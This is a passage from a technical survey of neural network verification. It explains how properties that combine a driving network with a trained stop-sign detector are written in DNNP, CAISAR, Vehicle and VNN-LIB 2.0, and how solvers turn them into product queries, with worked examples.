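However, the paper shows only two of these images. The P2 tasks on digits yielded 1,000 counterexamples, and the paper gives no measure of how many of the others resemble digits. One way to measure this would be to compare each with its nearest training image.

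The autoencoder's design gives some reason to expect an improvement. It has ten hidden neurons, so every image it produces is a fixed background plus a weighted mixture of ten learned patterns. P2 applies only to images that are within ε of such an output at every pixel, which almost always excludes random noise from the search. But these outputs need not be digits, so the search can still include shapes that nobody would write.

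### Other answers to the same problem

Later in 2022, Geng and colleagues described a class of images by the behaviour of neurons inside f instead of training a second network to do it. For each digit, they listed the neurons that were active for at least 99% of its training images and those active for at most 1%. An image follows the digit's pattern if all the neurons on the first list are active and all those on the second are inactive. Of the 980 zeros in the MNIST test set, 775 followed the pattern for zero, as did one image of another digit.

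They then used Marabou to prove that f correctly classifies every input that follows a pattern. The verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, whereas small regions around the training images covered none.

These results are stronger than the 50 proofs of P1, but they concern a different property. The patterns come from f itself, so a proof shows that f outputs "1" whenever its neurons behave as they usually do for a 1, but not that the picture is a 1. One test image labelled 7 follows the verified pattern for 1, which Geng and colleagues present as a sign that the data are imperfect. A separately trained detector could at least classify such an image differently from f.

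Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, also put extra networks into specifications, but they construct those networks by hand. A few ReLU neurons can compute many simple conditions exactly. The larger of two numbers, for instance, is

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

Boetius and Leue use such pieces to build networks that express requirements such as "this output never rises when that input rises". These extra networks are exact, so they add no detector errors to the property. The method only works for conditions that someone can write down, which excludes conditions like "this is a stop sign". Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work.

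A later attempt at a property like P3 suggests that the quick answers of 2022 depended on the networks having very different outputs. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, used several verifiers to check whether the first outputs of two networks always stay within 0.125 of each other. The networks had only five inputs, each between 0 and 1, yet every verifier ran out of time before deciding whether the property was true. A solver can stop as soon as it finds one input on which two networks disagree. To prove that they agree, which is what engineers who compress a network need, it has to rule out every such input.

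By October 2026, the idea had become part of a larger research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that rely on large pretrained models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), including Neider, one of NeSAL's designers, set out this agenda in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They propose that engineers divide the system into parts with explicit interfaces, rather than verify the model end to end. They cite the 2022 work as one way to state properties that relate a network's outputs to the symbols that later parts of the system use.

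They also ask that a component that reports a pedestrian supply its evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and that it be able to output "unknown". A neural predicate outputs only "yes" or "no", so the detector in the NeSAL stop-sign rule cannot output "unknown".

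## Languages that let one property name several networks

Only NSV, a modified version of Marabou that Xie and colleagues built for the purpose, could check NeSAL properties. Four other languages let one property name several networks. DNNP, CAISAR's version of WhyML, and Vehicle are meant for people to write in, and software translates the properties for existing solvers. The fourth, VNN-LIB 2.0, is the new version of the file format that solvers read directly.

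The examples below express the stop-sign rule in each language. Both networks take a greyscale image of 16 × 16 pixels, the size used in the 2022 traffic-sign experiments, stored as 256 numbers between 0 and 1. The driving network outputs four command scores, numbered 0 to 3, and score 3 is for "decelerate". The detector outputs one score. Under the rule, if the detector's score is at least 0.5, no command may score higher than "decelerate".

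### The stop-sign rule in DNNP, CAISAR and Vehicle

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, presented a tool that lets researchers write a property once and run it on many verifiers. Its property language, DNNP, is embedded in Python:

```
from dnnv.properties import *

f = Network("drive")
g = Network("detect")

Forall(
    x,
    Implies(
        And(0 <= x <= 1, g(x) >= 0.5),
        argmax(f(x)) == 3,
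    ),
)
```

The name in quotation marks is a placeholder, and the user supplies the network file when starting the tool. The property can then call the network like any Python function. Because the property is written in Python, it can also load a dataset or reuse the code that prepared the training images. DNNP does not require users to declare the sizes of a network's inputs and outputs.

DNNV translates properties for 13 verifiers, including Marabou and nnenum. Each verifier used to accept few benchmarks besides its own. Of 223 pairings of a verifier with a benchmark, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it. However, every problem in that study had a single network, and Shriver and colleagues define a verification problem as one network and one property. DNNP could express the stop-sign rule a year before NeSAL, but its designers do not report passing such a rule to a solver.

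CAISAR is a verification platform built on Why3, an established system for proving ordinary programs correct. It extends WhyML, the language of Why3, with vectors and machine-learning models:

```
goal stop_sign:
  let f = Model.read_model "drive.onnx" in
  let g = Model.read_model "detect.onnx" in
  let threshold = (0.5:t) in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 256 →
    (forall i. 0 ≤ i < 256 → 0.0 .≤ x[i] .≤ 1.0) →
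    let command = f @@ x in
    let score = g @@ x in
    threshold .≤ score[0] →
    forall j. 0 ≤ j < 4 → command[j] .≤ command[3]
```

A CAISAR property is written in WhyML and contains the path to each network's file. The operator @@ applies a network to a vector, and dots mark operations on floating-point numbers. WhyML has "forall" and "exists". It also checks types, so it rejects a property that uses a network where a number belongs. The length of each vector must be known in advance, because CAISAR replaces a vector with its separate elements.

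CAISAR can call nine solvers, of which six are specialised tools such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT and three are general logic solvers. When a property involves several networks, CAISAR merges them into one file, which not every solver can read. Alberti and colleagues could not run Marabou directly on a chain of two networks because Marabou did not support some of the operations in the merged file. They had to use its Python interface, which supports more of them.

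Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, describe a language that declares networks by their types:

```
@network
drive : Tensor Real [256] -> Tensor Real [4]

@network
detect : Tensor Real [256] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
brakes : Bool
brakes = forall x .
  (forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1) and detect x ! 0 >= 0.5 =>
    (forall j . drive x ! j <= drive x ! 3)
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, and the exclamation mark selects one of its elements. Vehicle's types include tensor sizes, so its compiler would reject a reference to output 4, since the last output is number 3. According to the *Networks* page of Vehicle's user manual, the user supplies the network files at compile time, so one specification can be used with many candidate networks.

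Vehicle sends its verification queries only to Marabou. It can also turn the property being verified into a loss function, which measures how badly a network violates the property during training. It can export the property to Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is hard to apply to computer vision because nobody can write down what makes an answer correct. A detector declared as a second network could supply part of that definition. Vehicle allows this, but their worked example has only one network.

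### Properties in metres, queries in scaled numbers

That example concerns a car that must stay on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. A small network reads the current and previous measurements of the car's position relative to the centre line, c and p, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, v. The property is

if −3.25 ≤ c ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25 then −1.25 < v + 2c − p < 1.25

The network never receives metres. Like most networks, it works best on scaled inputs, so the surrounding program converts the range from −4 to 4 into the range from 0 to 1. If x₀ and x₁ are the scaled measurements, then c = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4, which gives

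v + 2c − p = v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4

Vehicle makes this substitution, negates the property and writes one query for each way of breaking it:

- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + v ≤ 2.75
- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + v ≥ 5.25

In both queries, x₀ and x₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. An engineer who wrote these numbers by hand could easily get one wrong, and an expert on cars would have trouble checking them. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this difference between the property people understand and the one the solver checks.

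CAISAR offers a similar remedy. Users can write the scaling into the property, and CAISAR moves it into the network. Moving the scaling can make a query harder to solve. Alberti and colleagues tried ten ACAS Xu properties in their original physical units and in scaled numbers. PyRAT proved six of the scaled versions within the time limit but only two in physical units.

An image detector needs the same care. If the driving network takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the detector takes values from −1 to 1, the same 256 numbers represent different images in the two networks, so a property that gives both the same image has to include the conversion.

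### The same rule in VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new format on 14 December 2025, although Ladner and colleagues give 2026 as the year of its release. Roy and colleagues set out its theory in 2026. A query starts with a line giving the version number. Then come the network declarations and, after them, the assertions, which are the constraints that a counterexample must satisfy:

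```
(declare-network drive
  (declare-input X float32 [256])
  (declare-output Y float32 [4]))

(declare-network detect
  (declare-input U float32 [256])
  (declare-output S float32 [1]))

(assert (== X[0] U[0]))   ; repeat for every pixel
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))    ; repeat for every pixel
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))    ; repeat for every pixel

(assert (>= S[0] 0.5))
(assert (or (> Y[0] Y[3]) (> Y[1] Y[3]) (> Y[2] Y[3])))
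```

As in version 1.0, the file describes a violation. The last two lines require the detector to fire and some other command to outrank "decelerate".

Each declaration stands for one run of a network and introduces its own input. To give two networks the same image, the query has to equate their inputs pixel by pixel. Assertions can refer only to individual elements of a tensor, so the full query needs 256 equalities and 512 bounds. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would need 150,528 equalities. The format is better suited to being generated by a program than written by hand, and a language such as Vehicle or CAISAR's could generate these lines from a short property.

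| Language | How it names a network | How it applies one | Types | Quantifiers | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNP | `Network("detect")`, with the file supplied at run time | `g(x)` | Python values | "For every" | 13 verifiers |
| CAISAR | `read_model`, with the file path in the property | `g @@ x` | Numbers, vectors, models | "For every" and "there is" | Nine solvers |
| Vehicle | `@network`, with the file supplied at compile time | `detect x` | Tensors with their sizes | "For every" and "there is" | Marabou |
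| VNN-LIB 2.0 | `declare-network`, with the file supplied to the solver | One declaration per run | ONNX number types and tensor sizes | None written; the whole query asks "is there?" | Any solver that reads the format |

### A declaration is only an interface

A network declaration in VNN-LIB 2.0 specifies the numeric type and size of each input and output. It does not refer to a particular file or restrict the network's layers. The user links each declared network to an ONNX file when calling the solver. The solver matches inputs and outputs by order, so the variable names in the declaration need not match those in the file.

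Roy and colleagues chose this design because a query should constrain the function a network computes, regardless of the details of the file that stores it. Re-exporting a network often changes the names inside the file, which would break a query that relied on them. An engineer can also replace one stop-sign detector with another, even one with a different architecture, without editing the query.

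The drawback of this flexibility for neural predicates is that the query does not record which detector defines "stop sign", so the answer "unsat" is meaningful only together with the files the solver used. Vehicle records which networks were used by storing a hash of each network file, a short code computed from the file's contents. An Agda proof that relies on the result fails if the file has changed.

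### Several inputs, hidden layers and copies of a network

A declaration can contain any number of inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a photograph and ten numbers about it, and outputs a box around an object and 1,000 class scores. The two inputs and two outputs are tensors, each with its own name and size.

A query can also refer to values inside a network. The keyword `declare-hidden` gives a name to the output of an inner operation, which the author identifies by its name in the ONNX file:

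```
(declare-network drive
  (declare-input X float32 [256])
  (declare-hidden Z float32 [128] "layer_7")
  (declare-output Y float32 [4]))
```

This suits detectors that read a network's inner layers instead of the image, such as the bend classifier of Cheng and colleagues. The query declares the detector with an input of 128 numbers and sets them equal to Z. The name "layer_7" is the only part of the declaration that ties the query to one file, so exporting the network again may break the query.

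Two further keywords state how networks are related. The keyword `equal-to` declares another run of an earlier network, and both declarations must use the same file. The keyword `isomorphic-to` declares a network that has the same structure as an earlier one but may have different weights, as when engineers retrain a network or store its weights with less precision. A solver can then reuse results about one network, such as bounds on its neurons, when it analyses the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make solvers much faster. When engineers merged networks into a single file for version 1.0, they had no way to indicate to the solver that two parts of the file were copies.

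Neither keyword is likely to help with the stop-sign rule itself. A driving network and a detector normally have different structures.

### Types, meaning and the changing ONNX standard

Every tensor in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query has a number type from ONNX, such as float32 (32-bit floating-point numbers) or int32 (32-bit whole numbers). The two sides of a comparison must have the same type, as must the terms of a sum. For example, a query can compare the constant 0.5 with a float32 output but not with an int32 output. The type rules also require every index to lie within the declared size.

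The format does not convert between types, even where conversion would be harmless. If the driving network takes float32 images and a compressed detector takes float16 images, the line `(== X[0] U[0])` makes the stop-sign query fail its type check. A user can instead declare everything with the special type `real`, which lets the solver treat both networks as functions on exact real numbers.

Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as a single question about the supplied files: is there a choice of inputs that makes all the assertions true? The solver may choose only the inputs, since the networks determine every hidden value and output. For the stop-sign rule, with f₀ to f₃ as the four scores, the question is

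are there images x and u such that x = u, g(u) ≥ 0.5, and f_j(x) > f₃(x) for some j?

This definition depends on which function an ONNX file computes, but ONNX has no formal definition of that and changes from version to version. SMT-LIB, the common format for general logic solvers, avoids this difficulty because its queries contain the whole problem. VNN-LIB queries keep the networks in separate files by design, so that engineers can verify the files they deploy.

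Roy and colleagues therefore listed everything VNN-LIB needs to know about a network format and called such a list a network theory. A network theory has to specify:

- the number types, the values in each type, and how to compare, add and multiply them
- what counts as a tensor or a network, and how to find the sizes of a network's inputs and outputs
- how to refer to a value inside a network
- when two networks have the same structure
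- which function a network computes

The rules of VNN-LIB refer to this list, not directly to ONNX. If a future version of ONNX adds a number type, somebody has to update the network theory, but VNN-LIB stays the same. The rules would also work with another file format, such as PyTorch's.

The solver reads the ONNX version from the network files and, under the current rules, should report an error if the versions differ. That could easily happen with neural predicates, because the driving network and the detector may come from different organisations. Someone would then have to convert one of the files before verification.

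Roy and colleagues also wrote the grammar, type rules and meaning of VNN-LIB in Agda, which checked that they are consistent with one another. Others can use this formalization to prove that a translator or solver handles queries correctly, but it does not prove this for any existing solver. It also does not define the function that an ONNX file computes, which the network theory must supply. In 2024, a working group began to define that function for part of ONNX, but it has not announced a release date.

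### Properties that compare several runs

Many properties that need several declarations involve only one trained network. Suppose a network reads the distance to a stop sign and outputs a braking force, and the force must never be greater at a longer distance. A counterexample is a pair of distances where the network outputs more force at the longer one, so a single run cannot violate the property.

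Such a property is called a hyperproperty. *Hyperproperties*, as a class, relate several executions of a system to one another, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) gives robustness and fairness as examples for neural networks. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the braking query needs two runs of the same file:

```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input A float32 [1])
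  (declare-output B float32 [1]))

(declare-network brake_again
  (equal-to brake)
  (declare-input C float32 [1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))

(assert (>= A[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= C[0] 100.0))
(assert (< B[0] D[0]))
```

Before the format let a property refer to two runs, Boetius and Leue expressed hyperproperties by adding two hand-built auxiliary networks. An input network turns a box of numbers into the inputs that the property compares. A satisfaction network takes those inputs and the resulting outputs, and computes a number that is at least zero exactly when the property holds for them.

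In the braking example, the box contains every pair of distances a and b between 0 and 100 metres. The input network sorts each pair, and the satisfaction network subtracts the force at the longer distance from the force at the shorter one. Together with two copies of the braking network f, they compute

h(a, b) = f(min(a, b)) − f(max(a, b))

For a = 40 and b = 10, this is f(10) − f(40). The property is true if h is never negative in the box, which is an ordinary question about one larger network. Boetius and Leue prove that this works for any hyperproperty of this form. If n is the input network and s the satisfaction network, the larger network computes

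h(w) = s(x₁, ..., x_v, f(x₁), ..., f(x_v)), where (x₁, ..., x_v) = n(w)

They use the method for global specifications, which need careful wording. A rule that any two similar images must receive the same class would force the network to give every image the same class, because a chain of small changes can turn any image into any other. One of their alternatives limits how much the scores may change between similar images. Another adds a class meaning "not robust here", which the network may give to images near the boundary between two classes.

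For fairness, the input network makes one copy of a person's data for each value of a sensitive attribute, and the satisfaction network checks that all copies receive the same class. An attribute with five values therefore needs five copies of f. Boetius and Leue consider this definition of fairness too simple for real use, because a network satisfies it automatically if its designers leave the attribute out of its input.

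The stop-sign rule also fits their definition, with one run of f and a trained detector g inside the satisfaction network:

s = max(0.5 − g(x), f₃(x) − max(f₀(x), f₁(x), f₂(x)))

This number is at least zero if the detector's score is at most 0.5 or no command scores higher than "decelerate". Unlike their hand-built networks, s is only as reliable about stop signs as the detector it contains.

### What the languages cannot say or pass to a solver

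WhyML and Vehicle can express properties that their tools cannot translate for a neural network verifier. One example is "for every image in which the detector fires, there is a brightness setting at which f brakes", which has alternating quantifiers (a "for every" followed by a "there is"). To refute it, a verifier would have to find such an image and then prove that f does not brake at any brightness setting. Verifiers such as Marabou only search for one set of values that satisfies all the constraints, so they cannot do both in one query.

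CAISAR does not directly support alternating quantifiers, because it has to remove quantifiers when it translates a property for these verifiers. Vehicle reports an error if quantifiers alternate. Some Vehicle specifications are over 300 lines long, which can make the offending line hard to find, so the compiler checks the specification again with special type rules and uses the result to explain where the quantifiers alternate. VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot express the property because its assertions contain no quantifiers.

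If there are finitely many settings, the query can avoid the inner quantifier. For three settings, it declares three runs of f with `equal-to`, multiplies the pixels by a different constant for each, and requires f not to brake in any of them. Each additional setting needs another copy of the network, and the method does not work for a continuous range.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also limits arithmetic to addition, subtraction and multiplication, with no division, square roots or trigonometric functions. The 2026 competition included networks that predict how electricity flows through a power grid, and checking those predictions requires sines and cosines. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's designers put these calculations inside the network because the format could not express them.

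The same limit affects predicates that use embeddings. The condition cos(a, q) ≥ t, where a is the image's embedding and q that of a phrase, involves division and square roots. For a positive threshold t and embeddings other than zero, an author can rewrite it as

a · q ≥ 0 and (a · q)² ≥ t² (a · a)(q · q)

This uses only multiplication and addition, so VNN-LIB 2.0 can express it, but it is non-linear because it multiplies the network's outputs together. Vehicle rejects non-linear constraints because Marabou cannot handle them, and a solver that reads VNN-LIB 2.0 may not support them either. The strength predicates of Con_spec use linear comparisons, so they avoid this problem.

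None of these languages has operators for time, such as "always" or "until". A query can cover a fixed number of camera frames by declaring each network once per frame, so a rule about three frames must declare the driving network and the detector three times each. No fixed number of declarations can cover a journey of unknown length.

Daggitt and colleagues solved this problem for the car in the crosswind by dividing the proof. They wanted to show that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. They used Marabou to prove the property of a single decision, the one about v + 2c − p. They then used induction in Agda to extend the result to any number of steps, showing that if the car's state is safe at one step and the network's decision has that property, the next state is safe too.

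This needs equations for how the car moves and how the sensor measures its position. The stop-sign rule would need a description of how the camera image changes as the car approaches the sign, which is much harder to write. Agda also accepts Vehicle's report that the network satisfies the property without checking Marabou's result.

### Adoption in the 2026 competition

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 verification competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Every property in the track could still be written in VNN-LIB 1.0, and each benchmark also had a version in that format, which tools used when they encountered constructs they did not support. The 2.0 versions are therefore evidence that benchmark designers were willing to use the new format, but not that solvers could handle its new features.

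The competition's extended track contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for. Four of its six benchmarks existed only in the new format, VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues describe these as a non-linear benchmark about adaptive cruise control, two benchmarks based on ACAS Xu about monotonic and isomorphic networks, and one about a network with several kinds of input. Each had 50 queries, so 200 of the competition's 3,618 queries depended on the new format. None of the four appears to use a trained detector as a predicate.

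Support for VNN-LIB 2.0 varied between tools. PyRAT's developers extended it to handle properties with several networks and several inputs. SobolBox still read only version 1.0, and Agate's parser did not accept strict inequalities, which the stop-sign query above uses. Under the new standard, a tool can report such limits through a common command-line interface, for example that it accepts only one network per query. The organisers plan to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

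## Turning several networks into one verification query

The solver needs a single list of constraints, whichever language an engineer uses to write the property. For the stop-sign rule, the list has to cover the driving network f, the detector g and the condition that connects them. A single verification query that contains every network used in the property is called a product query.

### From networks to constraints

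Xie and colleagues build the product query from the networks' individual neurons. Their construction comes down to five steps:

1. For every neuron v, create a variable X_v for its output. If v is a ReLU neuron, also create a variable Y_v for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU.
2. For every ReLU neuron, add the equation for Y_v in terms of the previous layer, and add X_v = ReLU(Y_v).
3. Join the constraints of all the networks with "and".
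4. Link the inputs that the networks share, either by adding an equation for each pixel or by using the same input variables for both networks.
5. Add the precondition and the negation of the postcondition.

If F and G are the constraints for f and g, the result is

precondition and F and G and not postcondition

For the stop-sign rule, the negated postcondition is "g detects a stop sign and f does not output 'decelerate'". In the 2022 experiments on traffic signs, the networks for property P1 had 36 and 15 hidden neurons, so their query needed 51 ReLU equations, one per hidden neuron.

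Negating the property negates only its postcondition. The property has the form "if A then B", where A contains the precondition and all the network equations, so its negation is "A and not B". The ReLU equations therefore remain ordinary constraints, which solvers such as Marabou can handle.

### Why "unsatisfiable" means the property holds

The query is satisfiable exactly when some input violates the property. Suppose first that such an input exists, and let each variable take the value its neuron computes when both networks run on that input. These values satisfy the network equations, because the equations describe that computation. They also satisfy the precondition and the negated postcondition, because the input violates the property.

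Suppose a solver finds values that satisfy the query. The input variables describe an image. In the first layer, the pixels determine every Y, and each Y determines its X, so these variables must equal what the network computes on that image. Each later layer depends only on the one before it, so its variables must also be correct, up to and including the outputs. This holds for each network separately, so the image determines all the other variables. Since the values also satisfy the negated postcondition, the image is a counterexample.

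So f satisfies the property if and only if the negated query is unsatisfiable. Xie and colleagues wrote "satisfiable" when they stated this theorem, but they added that the original formula is then valid, which is true only if its negation is unsatisfiable. The proof treats both networks as exact functions on real numbers.

### A detector and a controller with one neuron each

A complete query fits on a few lines if each network has a single neuron. Let both networks read the inputs x₁ and x₂, which lie between 0 and 1:

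detector: g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

controller: f = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5)

The detector fires when g is at least 0.5, and the controller's output must then be at least 0.4. Let a and b be the sums that enter the two ReLUs. The negated query is

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- a = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and g = ReLU(a)
- b = 2x₁ − 0.5 and f = ReLU(b)
- g ≥ 0.5
- f < 0.4

No values satisfy all of these constraints. If g ≥ 0.5, the detector's neuron is on, so g = a and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0.5. Then b is at least 0.5, the controller's neuron is also on, and f = b ≥ 0.5. This contradicts f < 0.4, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

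A solver that splits on the two ReLUs would reach the same answer by checking four cases. In the two cases where the detector's neuron is off, g is zero and cannot reach 0.5. If the detector's neuron is on and the controller's is off, b ≤ 0 requires x₁ ≤ 0.25, but the detector fires only if x₁ ≥ 0.5. If both neurons are on, f is at least 0.5.

If the property required f to be at least 0.6 instead, the query would be satisfiable. The input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1 gives g = 0.5 and f = 0.5, so the detector fires and the controller's output is too low.

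If the query did not link the inputs, a solver could give the detector two ones and the controller two zeros. That gives g = 1 and f = 0, which satisfies the query but is not a counterexample.

### Parallel, serial and repeated networks

The stop-sign rule uses parallel composition, in which several networks read the same input. The combined network h outputs both results:

h(x) = (f(x), g(x))

In serial composition, also called stacking, the output of one network is the input of the next:

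h(x) = g(f(x))

For example, a network f may deblur a camera image before it is passed to a detector g. The query equates each output variable of f with an input variable of g, and the precondition usually constrains only the input of f.

Alberti and colleagues tested a property of this kind in CAISAR. The property required a chain of two networks to select a particular class whenever the first network's input was within 0.01 of an example from a dataset. With a one-hour limit, Marabou's Python interface reported that the property was false, while nnenum and PyRAT ran out of time.

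A property can also use repeated copies of one network on different inputs:

h(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′))

The copies have the same weights, but each needs its own variables because its neurons take different values. The rule that a car must never brake harder at a longer distance needs two copies. Local robustness needs only one, because an engineer can compute the output for the fixed image x* in advance.

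Properties often mix these forms. The bend classifier of Cheng and colleagues reads the values of neurons inside the driving network. If f₁ is the part of the driving network before those neurons and f₂ the part after them, the combination is

h(x) = (f₂(z), g(z)), where z = f₁(x)

Here f₁ is in series with both f₂ and g, which are in parallel with each other. The proof of correctness still applies, because the inputs determine every other value. It would not apply to a loop in which two networks each took the other's output as input.

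### One graph for a single-network verifier

To use a verifier that accepts only one network, engineers merge the networks into one ONNX file. The file describes a graph whose nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and whose edges carry arrays of numbers. To merge networks f and g in parallel, a program connects both to the same input and joins their outputs with the Concat operation.

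For the one-neuron networks, it is enough to put their weights in one table:

| | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| f | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

This is an ordinary layer of two neurons. Its outputs Y_0 and Y_1 are g and f, so VNN-LIB 1.0 can express the negated property:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
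(assert (>= Y_0 0.5))
(assert (< Y_1 0.4))
```

Deeper networks can be combined in the same way, one layer at a time, with zero weights wherever a neuron of f would otherwise read a neuron of g. If g has fewer layers than f, extra layers have to pass its values on unchanged, which two ReLU neurons can do for each value:

v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v)

Ladner and colleagues describe a similar approach in a competition benchmark, TLL Verify Bench. Its networks naturally have several parallel paths, but many tools accept only a plain chain of layers, so the benchmark's designer stacked the paths into ordinary layers with many zero weights.

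Some properties compare a network's output with its input. The autoencoder condition d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε is one of them, but the merged graph's output normally contains only g(x). A skip connection solves this by carrying the input past the layers to the output:

h(x) = (f(x), g(x), x)

The LinearizeNN benchmark uses this method. Its network controls an aircraft on a taxiway, and the property requires the output to stay close to a linear function of the input:

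Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

The numbers l and u set the permitted error. Because of VNN-LIB's limits, the benchmark's designers added a skip connection and a linear layer to the network so that the graph itself computes the comparison.

### CAISAR's graph editing

To merge networks automatically, CAISAR searches a formula for operations that VNN-LIB cannot express, moves them into the graph, and replaces them in the formula with the new graph's output. Alberti and colleagues illustrate this with two networks, n₁ and n₂, and three numbers, x₀, x₁ and ε:

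n₂(n₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + n₁(x₀) > 0

The formula uses n₁ twice, feeds one of its outputs to n₂, and does arithmetic on an input. CAISAR builds a new network n₃ that takes a list of all three numbers. Operations called Gather select each number from the list, and an addition computes x₁ + ε. The graph contains one copy of n₁ for x₀ and another for x₁. A Concat joins n₁(x₁) and x₁ + ε into the input for n₂, and a last addition produces the total. The formula that remains is about one network:

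n₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0

Alberti and colleagues restrict the editing to simple arithmetic. ONNX also has an If operation, which could represent conditional expressions, but few verifiers support it.

Editing the networks can slow a verifier down because CAISAR handles vectors one number at a time, while verifiers work best on large arrays. This happened to PyRAT on the ACAS Xu properties. On the same edited networks, nnenum gave the same answers as on the originals for seven of the ten properties, each in under ten seconds. It crashed on the other three because of a known bug in the code that reads ONNX files.

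### Moving the property into the network

The whole property can become part of the graph too. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a way to do this and a tool, DNNF, that implements it. Adversarial attacks are programs that search for changes to an image that alter a classifier's answer. They work on large networks, but they only test robustness. DNNF turns other properties into robustness questions so that the same programs can search for violations.

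For the one-neuron example, it would add layers that compute

s = ReLU(0.5 − g) + ReLU(f − 0.4)

The first term is zero when the detector fires, and the second is zero when the controller's output is at most 0.4. If both are zero, the input violates the property unless f = 0.4. The smallest value of s for any permitted input is 0.05, at x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 1, so no input violates the property.

The new network outputs s and the constant 0 as the scores of two classes, "no violation" and "violation". The property holds if "no violation" always has the higher score. An attack can start from any input and adjust it to reduce s, since s measures how far the input is from a violation.

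The general method handles any property made of linear inequalities. DNNF negates the property and rewrites it as a list of alternatives, each a set of inequalities that must all hold. It builds a separate network for each alternative, with one ReLU neuron per inequality. A skip connection supplies the original inputs if an inequality uses them, and an extra first layer maps numbers between 0 and 1 to each input's permitted range.

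Shriver and colleagues give the example of DroNet, a network that steers a drone and estimates the probability of a collision. If the probability is at most 0.1, the steering angle must be between −5 and 5 degrees. DroNet can break this rule by steering too far left or too far right, so DNNF creates two networks.

The original property holds exactly when all the new ones do, so both attacks and verifiers can use the reduction. DNNV's *Property Reduction* describes a version for verifiers that check output ranges instead of classes. The network then needs to output only s, and the verifier tries to prove that s is always above zero. DNNF itself never proves a property, as Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) note in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*.

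Shriver and colleagues also used the reduction on pairs of networks. They wrote 291 properties requiring two image classifiers to agree, one with 62,464 neurons and the other with more than 588,000. They could not run any of their five verifiers on these properties, because four did not support several networks or several paths through one network, and the fifth accepted only fully connected networks. The attacks did find violations. Verifier support has since improved, and α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, accepts general computation graphs.

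Agate, David Shriver's entry in the 2026 competition, uses a similar reduction but puts all the alternatives into a single network. A simple way to do this is to output the smallest of their sums, since one sum of zero is enough for a violation. For two alternatives, this is

min(s₁, s₂) = s₁ − ReLU(s₁ − s₂)

Agate came last in the main track. It proved 254 properties, but a late bug made the counterexamples it reported invalid. The organisers counted 955 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the encoding works.

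### Image sizes, scaling, winning classes and strict inequalities

Two networks trained by different organisations may expect different versions of the same picture. If the detector takes a smaller image, the query should use the larger image as the shared input and compute the smaller one from it. Halving the width and height by averaging, for example, gives each new pixel u the value

u = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 4

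This resizing is linear, so it fits into a query or an extra layer. It should match the method the deployed system uses to shrink images, or the proof will cover different images from the ones the system processes. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by training f and g on images of the same size.

Scaling is also linear. Many image networks take pixels from which a program has subtracted a mean m before dividing by a standard deviation σ:

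u = (x − m) / σ

Shriver and colleagues use the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST as an example, with m = 0.2860 and σ = 0.3530. Pixel values between 0 and 1 become values between about −0.81 and 2.02, and a permitted change of 0.1 becomes about 0.28.

If only the detector uses this scaling, and m and σ are the same for every pixel, an engineer can build the conversion into the detector's first layer instead of adding it to the query. If that layer computes Wu + b, then

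Wu + b = (W/σ)x + (b − Wm/σ)

where Wm means W multiplied by a list in which every entry is m. This changes the weights but adds no operations to the graph. DNNV uses the same kind of algebra to absorb batch normalization, a scaling step inside many networks, into a neighbouring layer.

Conditions on which class scores highest can produce many alternatives. The rule "f answers class c" is violated if any other class scores at least as high as c. The traffic-sign networks in the 2022 experiments had 43 outputs, so there are 42 ways to break the rule, and DNNF would create 42 networks. If a detector g also chooses the class with the highest score, the condition "g answers 'stop sign'" adds no alternatives, because "stop sign" has to beat every other class at once.

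The query must specify whether a tie counts as a violation. If c and another class share the highest score, the deployed program may still answer c, for instance because c comes first on its list. A query that counts every tie as a violation could then return an image on which the system behaves correctly.

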